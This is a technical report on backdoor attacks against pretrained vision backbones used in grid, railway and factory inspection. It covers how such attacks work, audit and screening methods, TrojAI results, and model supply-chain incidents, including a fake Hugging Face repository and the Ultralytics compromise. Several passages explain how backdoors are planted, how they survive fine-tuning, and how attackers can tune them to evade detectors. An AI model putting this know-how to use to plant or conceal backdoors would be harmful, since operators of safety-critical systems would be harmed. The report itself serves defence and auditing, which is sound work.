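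In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) attacked models that answer questions about pictures, many of which contain a frozen CLIP backbone or a similar one. A trigger too faint to see made the models describe any picture as if it were one the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time and required no knowledge of the larger model or its task. They also tried two poisoning attacks on CLIP backbones, which barely moved the features towards the chosen picture. Altering the weights therefore gives much finer control than poisoning, though poisoning may be enough to cause a wrong label.

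Anyone can get the materials for these attacks by downloading a clean backbone and collecting pictures from the web. Getting other people to use the altered file is harder, because the attacker has to be the publisher, break into the publisher's account, or upload a convincing copy. Gu and colleagues found that users of one early model collection would probably not have noticed a swap. One model's file did not match its published hash, probably because of an innocent update, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

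### Altered architecture

A published model also comes with a definition of the network, which tells the computer what calculations to run. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in this definition by adding a small step that checks the input for a trigger. When the trigger is present, the step adds a fixed set of numbers to the features, which pushes them towards the attacker's goal. Otherwise it adds zero, so the model behaves exactly as before. The attacker has to change the definition before the company downloads it, but doesn't have to poison any data or retrain the model.

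The attack's trigger is text, so it doesn't carry over directly to an inspection camera that receives only pictures. The paper also cites earlier architectural backdoors that changed the labels ordinary classifiers gave, which is closer to inspection. Fine-tuning would probably not remove such a backdoor, because training adjusts the weights and leaves the extra step in the model's definition.

A company can largely avoid this problem by loading downloaded weights into its own trusted copy of the definition. That is easy for a standard design such as ResNet-50, but harder for a newer model that comes with its own code. Briglia and colleagues warn that even careful readers of the code can overlook such a change. (Model files can also contain malicious code that attacks the computer itself, which is a separate problem.)

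### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place

If a company freezes the backbone, training the head on clean pictures cannot change the features g(x + t) that the attacker set.

Full fine-tuning changes the backbone, but nothing in the company's pictures directly corrects its reaction to the trigger, just as nothing corrected the reaction to tennis balls and wire fences in the experiments by Salman and colleagues. But the weights that react to the trigger also help process ordinary pictures, so adjusting them for the new task can damage the backdoor by accident.

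Retraining several or all of a model's layers often disabled older backdoors. Yao and colleagues tried four defences against one of these, Latent Backdoor. Only retraining several layers disrupted it, and that sometimes reduced accuracy. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall in Latent Backdoor's success rate from 99 per cent to zero when the victim retrains every layer. On that evidence, the grid company could feel fairly safe, because it fully fine-tuned its insulator model. But Jin and colleagues then designed an attack for victims who retrain every layer.

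### A backdoor that fine-tuning activates

The Poison-then-Hide attack puts a dormant backdoor in a published backbone. The victim activates it by fine-tuning the whole network on clean pictures.

The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the model to imitate what the victim will do, and looks for a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original. The attacker then trains the backbone on the backdoor and the victim's expected task together. Finally, the attacker trains it further to suppress the backdoor, so that the published file no longer reacts to the trigger. In a test with a ResNet-50 and the RESISC set of aerial pictures, the trigger worked on 0.01 per cent of pictures before the victim's fine-tuning and on 87 per cent afterwards. The fine-tuned model was 93 per cent accurate on clean pictures.

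Training on the expected task seems to be a large part of why the backdoor survives. Jin and colleagues saved versions of the backbone that had learned the task to different degrees, and the backdoor tended to survive better in those that had learned the task better (a correlation of 0.54). They suggest that the backdoor and the task come to depend on the same features, so fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite them. This is plausible, but they say their mathematics does not prove it. The type of trigger also matters. Fixed patterns such as random noise worked before fine-tuning but mostly stopped working afterwards.

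The usual attack success rate can exaggerate results like these. It counts every picture that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, including pictures that really belong there. If half the pictures belong to that class, a trigger that does nothing will score about 50 per cent. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter rate:

strict rate = (pictures from other classes that the trigger switches to the chosen class) / (all pictures from other classes)

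The two measures can give very different results. On tissue slides sorted into "tumour" and "no tumour", the Latent Backdoor attack scored 57 per cent on the usual measure and 1.9 per cent on the strict one.

The test most relevant to inspection used UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs of different kinds of land use. The attacker prepared the backdoor with pictures from RESISC, and the victim fine-tuned on UC Merced, so they shared no pictures. The trigger was meant to make the model classify images as parking lots.

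| Backbone | Usual success rate | Strict success rate | Best earlier attack with a chosen answer, strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| CLIP | 61.0% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | 55.8% | 39.7% | 5.3% |

The results for ResNet-50 hardly varied over five runs, but those for CLIP had a 95 per cent margin of error of 17 points either way. Even so, full fine-tuning clearly didn't protect any of the three backbones reliably. Having far more training data than the attacker didn't help either. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the attack's usual success rate was still 55 per cent even though the victim had about 200 times as many pictures as the attacker. A single run with LoRA, the lighter kind of fine-tuning, gave about the same figure.

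Jin and colleagues also tested seven defences on the RESISC models. The first six rows below are for ResNet-50, and all success rates use the usual measure.

| Defence | What it is meant to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect a backdoored model | Missed all 5 published models; flagged 1 of 5 fine-tuned ones, but pointed to the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Detect a backdoored backbone | Missed all 10 |
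| Fine-Pruning | Remove rarely used parts of the network | 60% success after fine-tuning, compared with 87% without pruning |
| MIMIC | Retrain the model to match a clean one | Under 4% at first, then 7 to 47% after more clean fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Reject suspicious pictures | Rejected 79% of clean pictures |
| MARTINI | Reconstruct the trigger and train against it | 82% success after more clean fine-tuning |
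| CLIP-Inspector | Detect and repair a backdoored CLIP model | Flagged all 5 CLIP models; success fell to 2% and accuracy stayed at 95% |

Several of these defences seem to work until the company trains the model again. Pruning the fine-tuned model cut the attack's success rate to 20 per cent, but it also cut accuracy from 93 to 62 per cent. When the researchers retrained the model to recover the lost accuracy, the attack's success rate rose to 48 per cent. A company that tests a repaired model only once, before its next round of training, could easily overestimate how well the repair worked.

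MIMIC did best when it had a clean backbone to copy, but a company that had one could use that instead. Only CLIP-Inspector both found and repaired the backdoored models. About 2 per cent of RESISC pictures show the attacker's chosen class anyway, so an attack success rate of 2 per cent means the backdoor had practically gone. But the method works only on CLIP, so it cannot show that the ResNet-50 in file A is clean.

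### How well the attacker must know the task

To use Poison-then-Hide, an attacker has to predict what the victim will use the model for, choose an answer that the victim's system will be able to give, and collect suitable pictures. These requirements are an important limit on claims that the attack could affect several industries at once. Jin and colleagues do not claim that it works on unrelated tasks.

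They tested the limit with two sets of digits. The attacker prepared a backdoor using photographs of house numbers. When the victim also fine-tuned on house numbers, the strict success rate was 45 per cent. When the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, it fell to 0.04 per cent, although the model read 99 per cent of the digits correctly. Both tasks have the same ten answers, so the change in the look of the pictures was enough to defeat the attack. (The comparison is not exact, because in the first case the victim's house numbers included pictures that the attacker had used. Another of their tests suggests that such an overlap weakens the attack, if anything.)

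Insulators, track and metal parts differ far more than two sets of digits do, so a Poison-then-Hide backdoor prepared for insulators would probably have no effect at the railway or the factory. The danger is greater within one industry. Two grid companies' photographs of similar insulators may differ no more than the RESISC and UC Merced datasets do, and the attack still worked across that difference.

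### Reaching all three companies

An attacker who wanted the grid company, the railway and the factory all to miss real faults would first need all three to use the same altered backbone. If they downloaded file A from its original publisher, the attacker must have changed it there or interfered with its pretraining. Uploading an altered copy somewhere else is easier, but then all three companies would have to choose that copy and keep using it until the attacker was ready.

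The backdoor would then have to work on three tasks. The railway and the factory froze their backbones, so an attack like BadEncoder could work against them. Jia and colleagues designed it to target several tasks at once, but the attacker needs a trigger and at least one example picture for each answer they want. Pictures of sound track are easy to find, but pictures of the factory's own metal parts may not be public, so the attacker might need help from someone at the factory or one of its suppliers to get them.

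To target the grid company, the attacker would need something like Poison-then-Hide and a good collection of insulator pictures. None of these studies put both kinds of backdoor into one backbone, and nobody knows whether they would interfere with each other.

An attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the camera or into the image files. A sticker worked on a real stop sign, so a visible mark might work on track or on a metal part if the backbone is frozen. Poison-then-Hide uses a faint change across the whole picture, limited to 8 brightness levels like the attacks in the previous section, so the attacker would again have to get into the grid company's image files.

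An attacker who can download a frozen backbone and alter a company's image files may not need a backdoor, because they can already make adversarial examples. A backdoor is worth the extra effort mainly because one simple pattern can work on every picture, and perhaps on real objects, without new calculations for each one. But the attacker risks someone discovering the altered file before they can use the backdoor.

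A coordinated attack could therefore, in principle, hide chosen faults at all three companies, but the attacker would need several separate successes. An attack on several companies that do the same job with the same frozen backbone is much more plausible, since one set of example pictures and one trigger could work for all of them.

### Disruption or a chosen wrong answer

An attacker who only wants to cause errors has an easier task, because the trigger only has to corrupt the features. The attacker doesn't need to know what each company inspects or which outputs its system can produce. Liu and Zhang also built such an attack, and report that it is more efficient than their version with a chosen picture. If companies keep the shared backbone frozen, one trigger of this kind could disrupt systems in all three industries.

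Full fine-tuning seems to be a better defence against disruption. Jin and colleagues included NeuBA, an earlier attack that aims only to cause errors, in their UC Merced tests. After full fine-tuning, the trigger had almost no effect. The ResNet-50 model misread 12.7 per cent of pictures with the trigger and 12.3 per cent of clean ones. With CLIP, the rates were 8.7 and 8.4 per cent. This is one attack on one dataset, and a disruptive version of Poison-then-Hide might do better.

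The two aims differ less than they seem to in a system that outputs only "cracked" or "sound". Spoiled features may push every picture with the trigger to the same output. The company misses faults if that output is "sound" and gets false alarms if it is "cracked". An attacker who doesn't know the head can't predict which will happen. If both are equally likely at each company, the chance of missed faults at all three is one in eight.

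People also notice false alarms sooner than missed faults. If the factory's sorting gate suddenly rejects every part, staff will stop the line and inspect by hand, which is expensive but ends the attack quickly. Staff get no such warning when the gate misses a crack.

Hiding a fault is also harder if the company takes several pictures of each object. Suppose a drone takes three photographs of every insulator, the company sends a crew if the model finds a crack in any of them, and the trigger works on each photograph independently. At the strict rate for CLIP, 49 per cent, the attacker would hide the crack in all three only 12 per cent of the time (0.49³). At the ResNet-50 rate of 87 per cent, the attacker would succeed 66 per cent of the time. To cause a false alarm, the trigger needs to work on only one photograph, which would happen 87 per cent of the time even at the CLIP rate. In practice,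 photographs of the same insulator are similar, so the trigger would tend to work on all of them or none, and extra pictures would protect the company less than these figures suggest.

### Evidence from working systems

None of these studies reports a backdoored vision model in a working power grid, railway or factory. The researchers attacked their own models and datasets.

Among these researchers, only Carlini and colleagues searched for a real attack. They looked in two web datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset, they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could examine only a sample of the domains whose pictures had changed. Their last check was in August 2022, so their findings don't cover the years since.

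Attackers have compromised other widely used parts of the AI supply chain. Briglia and colleagues point to a recent incident involving LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to language models. However, that incident involved software rather than a model with a hidden trigger.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor would be hard to recognise. If the railway's model missed a defect because of a trigger, the engineers would most likely blame the miss on an ordinary error. They could check for a trigger only if they had kept the original pictures of the missed defects and could search them for a shared pattern.

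## Auditing a pretrained model for backdoors

Since the effects of a backdoor look like ordinary errors, an operator has a better chance of finding one by searching the model than by studying missed faults. An audit should take these steps in order:

1. Establish what the auditor can see: the weights, the training pictures or only the outputs.
2. Test the published file exactly as downloaded.
3. Train it for the company's own task.
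4. Test the trained system.
5. Screen pictures for triggers while the system is in use.

The company needs the fourth step because fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor such as Poison-then-Hide. It should repeat that step whenever it retrains the model. It should also record the hash of each file it tests, because each result applies only to the file tested.

### What the auditor can see

| Access | What the auditor can do | Typical case |
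|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Cover or shuffle parts of a picture and see whether the answer changes | A supplier's sealed camera |
| Features as well | Check whether the features behave normally and match the picture | A backbone that runs as an online service |
| Weights | Search for a trigger; examine or remove neurons | A downloaded backbone |
| Training pictures | Look for planted pictures | Rare for a published backbone |

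Each row except the last adds to what the auditor can do in the row above; a publisher could offer the last separately. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can still do a little. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called PatchProcessing, which removes and shuffles parts of a picture and checks whether the answer changes. It caught between 41 and 84 per cent of pictures with a trigger, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 23 to 32 per cent of clean ones.

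### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, assumes that a planted trigger is an unusually easy way to change a model's answer. For each answer y that the model can give, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model answer y for other pictures. A mask m sets where the pattern covers the picture, and d sets its colours:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

choose m and d to minimise: average error(h(x′), y) + λ · (size of m)

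The constant λ controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. Suppose a 30-pixel patch is enough to make the model label any picture "parking lot", while every other label requires a patch of at least 300 pixels. "Parking lot" is then probably the attacker's target. The auditor needs the model's weights and some clean pictures, but not the training data.

A published backbone outputs features rather than class labels, so the auditor has to train a head before using Neural Cleanse. A head trained for inspection may not help, because the method finds a trigger pattern for each class and looks for one whose size is far from the median. With only two classes, "cracked" and "sound", both sizes are always equally far from the median, so neither stands out. If the backbone is frozen, the auditor could instead train a temporary head with hundreds of everyday classes. A trigger that gives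 every picture the same features should push them all into one of those classes, whatever the attacker's intended target.

DECREE avoids the problem by working on the backbone directly. It searches for a small pattern that makes the features of different pictures nearly identical, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. According to Huang and colleagues, it uses part of the original training data, which few operators can get. Its detection rate also seems to depend heavily on the type of attack. When Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) used it in *DEFUSE* to pick out individual pictures with a trigger, it caught 77 per cent of them when the attacker had poisoned CLIP's training data, but only 0.1 per cent when the attacker had used BadEncoder to alter the weights of a small ResNet.

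CLIP can compare an image with any written label, so an auditor can search it for triggers without training a classification head. CLIP-Inspector searches this way, and it found Poison-then-Hide in CLIP models and repaired them.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of rounds that began in 2020. In most of them, research teams wrote software to separate clean models from backdoored ones. The US standards institute, NIST, ran the software on models the teams had never seen.

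The teams settled on two approaches, one of which is trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger as Neural Cleanse does. The other, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights and is much faster because it needs no images. But it works best on small models, and the auditor needs similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

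The results are AUROC scores, which here give the probability that a backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a clean one. The best scores were between 0.86 and 0.93 in five rounds of image classifiers, and 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds of object detectors. Scores depended heavily on the method. In February 2021, one team scored 0.93 and another 0.61 on the same task.

Backdoors are harder to find in object detectors, because the trigger could affect any of many boxes in a picture. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per detector, while the programme allowed ten minutes. A new method, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds and correctly classified 94 per cent of 594 detectors, about half of which were backdoored. Scanners adapted from image classification were right 61 per cent of the time. An operator that retrains YOLO should therefore ask whether an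 auditor's tools were designed for detectors.

When NIST and its partners ran detectors from three early rounds on models from the other rounds, many did well only on the round they were written for. Some teams' later detectors generalised better, but detectors remained sensitive to how a model was trained, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An inspection model trained on 158 pictures of rubber rings is very different from any model in these rounds.

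False alarms arose because clean models learn shortcuts of their own, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass, and a trigger search can find these too. A search of an ImageNet backbone might well report its reaction to wire mesh. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them. A railway that gets this kind of false alarm has therefore found a real weakness in its model, although nobody planted it. One of the programme's teams reduced these alarms by checking whether a reconstructed pattern merely contained the real differences between two classes, which improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent.

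Weak backdoors may be harder to find than strong ones. The evidence comes from language models and is mixed. In one round of tests, detectors did almost as well on backdoors that often failed as on reliable ones. In another, four detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, but on 12 models with weaker backdoors their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. If vision models behave like the language models in the second round, Poison-then-Hide backdoors in CLIP and DINOv2 may be harder to detect, because the trigger worked on fewer than half of the pictures from other classes.

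### Removing a backdoor

An operator may want to remove a suspected backdoor rather than discard the model. Fine-Pruning relies on the observation that neurons that react to a trigger often stay inactive on clean pictures. The auditor runs clean pictures through the network, deletes the least active neurons and then fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. This requires the weights and clean pictures, but not the trigger. Fine-Pruning did not stop Poison-then-Hide.

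TrojAI scored removal methods by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original rate) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy is lost. A method that removes every backdoor but halves accuracy scores 0.5, as does one that halves the attack's success rate without changing accuracy.

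In a test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning cut the attack success rate to 24 per cent, but it left backdoored models with 71 per cent accuracy and clean models with 51 per cent. Most models are presumably clean, so an operator who prunes every model as a precaution could do more harm than good.

A method that corrects the network's internal signals for each picture did much better. It reduced attack success to 7 per cent, kept accuracy at 96 per cent or more, and scored 0.94. (The final report also gives 0.97, which does not fit its other figures.) But its designers had trained it on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and it needed 300 clean reference pictures. In a related test, replacing those pictures with ones from a different domain raised attack success from 18 to 29 per cent. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor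 completely without harming the model.

### Screening pictures in operation

Screening checks each incoming picture for a trigger, without having to establish whether the model has a backdoor. BackdoorIDS needs only the picture and the backbone's features. It divides the picture into 256 squares, covers them one by one in random order, and records the features after each step until three-quarters of the picture is hidden. The features of a clean picture change gradually. If the picture contains a trigger, the trigger dominates the features until enough of it is covered, and then the features change abruptly. The method flags the picture if the recorded features fall into more than one cluster.

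Huang and colleagues tested it on four attacks, with a trigger in 5 per cent of the pictures. They counted every flagged picture as a wrong answer when they measured accuracy.

| Attack and pictures | Triggers caught | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 96% | 17% | 99% → 5% | 79% → 66% |
| Drupe, road signs | 83% | 19% | 83% → 8% | 75% → 56% |
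| BadCLIP, ImageNet, CLIP with a ResNet | 93% | 28% | 100% → 7% | 57% → 42% |
| BadCLIP, ImageNet, CLIP with a transformer | 96% | 26% | 100% → 4% | 61% → 47% |
| BadVision, captions | 97% | 24% | 99% → 3% | 85 → 69 (caption score) |

The method catches most triggers but also flags many clean pictures. If an inspection train takes 10,000 pictures a day, someone would have to review roughly 1,700 to 2,800 of them, almost all clean. Even in these tests, where one picture in 20 had a trigger, only 15 to 22 per cent of the flagged pictures had one. Huang and colleagues report that a different setting brings false alarms close to zero and still catches more triggers than rival methods. An operator should try that setting on its own pictures first.

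Screening took 0.03 to 0.2 seconds per picture for the classifiers on a powerful graphics card. That is fast enough for photographs that a planner reads a week later, but it may be too slow for a sorting gate. Under heavy JPEG compression, the method failed to recognise the triggers in one of the CLIP models, so it may be useless for a trackside camera with a poor connection.

Chen and colleagues, some of whom also designed the noisy-alignment attack described earlier, developed DEFUSE. It adapts an image generator to produce a picture from the backbone's features, then uses DINOv2 to compare that picture with the original. If the trigger has given a photograph of a dog the features of a banana, the generator produces a picture of a banana, and the mismatch exposes the trigger. The operator needs the backbone's features, a public image generator, a trusted second backbone and a large set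 of ordinary pictures, but doesn't need to know anything about the attack.

Across seven attacks on ImageNet pictures, DEFUSE caught 76 to 98 per cent of the triggers, and 77 to 92 per cent of the pictures it flagged had one. The main results don't include false-alarm rates, but methods that did no better than guessing were right about half the time when they flagged a picture, which suggests that half the test pictures had triggers. If so, DEFUSE wrongly flagged between about 8 and 23 per cent of clean pictures. In a harder test, where only 1 per cent of the data was infected and each method could discard at most 10 per cent of the data, DEFUSE stopped just one kind of attack.

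An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can also alter an image to deceive it. In a small test with 50 images, this attack reduced DEFUSE's AUROC to 0.78, but adding random noise to the images before checking them brought it back to 0.90.

There are no published results for either method on inspection images, and DEFUSE may be poorly suited to them. Its tests used attacks meant to make the model mistake an image for a banana or a parrot. An attacker who wants a cracked insulator to pass as sound would make the model give it the features of a sound insulator, and the generator would draw an insulator. DINOv2 would rate the two images as very similar, so the comparison could easily miss the trigger. BackdoorIDS might have a similar problem if the features change only from those of one insulator to those of another.

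### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All these methods look for traces that known attacks leave behind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can sometimes leave none. They consider a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier h̃ with two possible answers, −1 and 1, and keeps a secret key k. For any input x, the key lets the trainer compute a slightly altered input that reverses the answer:

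h̃(Activate(x, k)) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. This includes any test an auditor could realistically run on a large model.

One backdoor described in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can be added to any classifier, but it is undetectable only to an auditor who can't look inside the model. The backdoored classifier checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and reverses its answer if they do. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Someone who has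 seen inputs that trigger the backdoor still can't make a new one without the key.

Another kind of backdoor can escape an auditor who has both the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. Detecting this would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features, a simple learning method, and proved a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer, but not for deep backbones such as ResNet, CLIP or DINO.

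The theorem shows that a clean audit of file A's weights can never be a general proof of safety, because the auditor would need to rule out attacks that leave no practical trace. It does not show that such an audit is hopeless. The situation is worse for the factory's sealed robot camera, because the signature construction applies to any model inside it and the factory can test only its outputs. As with other faint alterations, the attacker would probably still need access to the image files.

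The proofs also limit what the robustness tests described earlier can show. An attacker could plant such a backdoor in a model trained to resist adversarial examples. Every picture would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish the model from a robust one.

An operator might still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, and Reese and colleagues credit this work with showing that such an approach could be practical. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do it, all with serious limits:

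- The trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure with properly random numbers. This costs far more than ordinary training, and it comes too late for a file that is already published.
- The operator could train the model further. But the signature backdoor can survive this, and whether the backdoors hidden in the random numbers can also survive is an open question.
- The operator could add random noise to each input before classifying it. This works only if the operator knows how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan around it, and enough noise to be safe might also hide a hairline crack.

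### What a flag or a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 published models has a backdoor, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Nobody has measured the true share of backdoored models, so the 1 in 1,000 is purely an assumption. Among 100,000 models, the test would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 90 | 10 |
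| 99,900 clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models (about 1.8 per cent) are backdoored, so a flag justifies investigating the model but not accusing its publisher. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 24 per cent of the models flagged by both are backdoored. But a natural shortcut can trigger both tests, so their false alarms are unlikely to be independent.

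The assumed rates are also optimistic. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 catches about 60 per cent of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. To catch 90 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, it would need an AUROC of about 0.98, which is higher than any that the TrojAI teams reported for trigger inversion on vision models.

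Only 10 of the 94,915 models that pass are backdoored, or about 1 in 9,500, assuming the attacker didn't prepare for the test. If an attacker has tuned the backdoor until the test flags it no more often than a clean model, the probability after a pass is still 1 in 1,000.

The company can measure the detection rate for its own models by planting known backdoors in copies of the file and checking whether the auditor finds them. If the auditor finds all 20 planted backdoors, the true detection rate for that type could still be as low as 86 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The railway could then truthfully claim that it tested a file with a specific hash, before and after training, using named methods and settings. It could also claim that these methods found all 20 planted backdoors of a stated type and none in the file itself, but not that the model is free of backdoors.

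### One audit for many operators

Shared models make audits more necessary but also cheaper. The railway and the factory both use file A with a frozen backbone, so one search of that file for backdoors covers both. Together they could pay for a far longer search than either could afford alone. Each would still have to test its own head, and the grid company would have to test its fine-tuned weights separately.

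But if the shared audit misses a backdoor, every company that relies on it is wrong at the same time. Separate audits don't solve this if they all use the same tool, because ten companies that run one program with the same settings on the same file will most likely all get the same result. Ten clean reports would then be little more evidence than one. Two methods that each miss 10 per cent of backdoors would both miss only 1 per cent if their misses were independent, but nearly 10 per cent if they looked for the same traces. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the gain on unseen models varied.

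Attackers can also prepare for a well-known audit by downloading a public tool and adjusting their backdoor until the model passes. The published clean result would then encourage more companies to use the model. Researchers within TrojAI showed how an attacker might do this with GRASP, a way to train backdoors to evade detectors that search for triggers by following a model's gradients. An auditor who serves many operators should therefore keep some tests secret, as NIST did with the models it used to judge the teams.

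The auditor's tools may share components with the models under test. DEFUSE uses DINOv2 to check whether two pictures match. If the audited system is also built on DINOv2, a flaw in that backbone could affect both the system and the check, so the auditor should use an unrelated backbone for the comparison.

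## Controlling where models and updates come from

A clean audit doesn't protect the railway if a different file reaches the camera, or if somebody has altered the software that loads the model. Suppose the railway wants to replace file A with a newer backbone. The new file has to be moved from the publisher's repository to the cameras, and each step can go wrong in a different way.

| Step | What the railway does | Failure this prevents |
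|---|---|---|
| Choose the source | Downloads from the original publisher's account | Installing an impostor's copy |
| Verify | Checks the signature and the full hash | Using a file that somebody altered after publication |
| Load | Opens the file on an isolated computer, in a format that holds only numbers | Running malicious code packaged with the model |
| Store | Keeps an approved copy on its own servers | Depending on a page that can change or disappear |
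| Pin | Specifies the exact version of every file and library | Receiving an update that nobody chose |
| Release in stages | Updates a few cameras first | Disabling every camera with one faulty update |
| Roll back | Keeps the previous working set ready to restore | A long outage while engineers look for the cause |

### Choosing the source

Popularity is weak evidence of who published a model. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By early May, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was imitating it. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that it copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a loading script. On Windows computers, the script installed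 a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatically created accounts. The download count therefore does not show how many victims there were, and nobody has established that number.

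The harm came through code, in the loading script, and the attack didn't depend on the model's weights at all. Checking the repository's hashes for changes would not have helped either. The script fetched its commands from a separate web page, so the attacker could change what it did without touching any file in the repository. (The function that fetched them had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.)

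A company can avoid most impostors by following a link from the publisher's own website or paper instead of searching the repository site. It should record the exact account name and have a second person confirm it. A copy on another account isn't necessarily malicious, and one of the most downloaded YOLO models on Hugging Face is a copy. But the company should use a copy only if its hash matches the original's.

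### What hashes and signatures prove

SHA-256, a common type of hash, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code, but the company has to compare all 64 digits to get this protection. Torchvision puts only the first eight in the names of its weight files, which is enough to detect a damaged download. Eight digits allow only about 4.3 billion values (16⁸), so an attacker with an ordinary computer could make small changes to a malicious file until those eight digits matched.

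A matching hash shows that two files are identical, not that either is genuine. If an attacker controls the page that displays the hash, they can replace the file and the hash together. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, hash)

Verify(public key, hash, s) = valid or invalid

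The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a tool for signing models. A model is often a folder of several files, so the tool lists the hash of each file and signs the list. If anyone changes a file, even a small configuration file, signature verification fails.

Publishers sometimes lose their private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a signing service that works with the OpenSSF tool, therefore uses temporary keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account for about ten minutes. It also records the signature in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

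The company must decide in advance whose signatures it will accept, because a camera that accepts any valid signature has little protection. The Privacy Filter impostor, for example, could have signed the fake repository under its own account, and the signature would have been valid.

A signature proves who published a file and that the file is unchanged, but the signed model can still contain a backdoor. The publisher may have added it deliberately or introduced it unknowingly by training on poisoned images. The company therefore still has to test the model, but a signature or a full hash lets it confirm that the file on its cameras is the one the auditor tested.

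### Build provenance and the attack on a YOLO library

Build provenance is a record of how a piece of software was built, including the source code and the build system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, defines three levels for it. At level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which makes it harder for a developer to forge. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds so that one can't tamper with the next.

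A December 2024 attack on the Ultralytics software library shows both the value and the limits of such records. Many people use the library to run and retrain YOLO detectors, and the widely downloaded adetailer models depend on it. It had 61 million downloads at the time, according to HiddenLayer's investigation, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

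On 4 December, somebody proposed two changes to a project repository, using branch names that contained commands. The project's automated system ran those commands. The attacker then got malicious code into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 through a cache of files that the build system reuses, according to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) from PyPI, the public index where Python users get their libraries. When a program created a YOLO model, the code installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

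*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that one user noticed the compromise after finding that the published package differed from the source code on GitHub. Another saw processor use jump to 100 per cent. The developers released two clean versions, but on 7 December the attacker published two more malicious ones, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. This time the attacker bypassed the build system and uploaded them directly, using an old access token that the project hadn't revoked.

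Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had genuine provenance records showing that the project's own build system had published them. Those records helped investigators narrow their search but would not have stopped anyone from installing the packages. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had none, so an installer that required provenance records would have refused both. SLSA level 3 is also meant to prevent the kind of attack that produced the first two versions, because it forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses.

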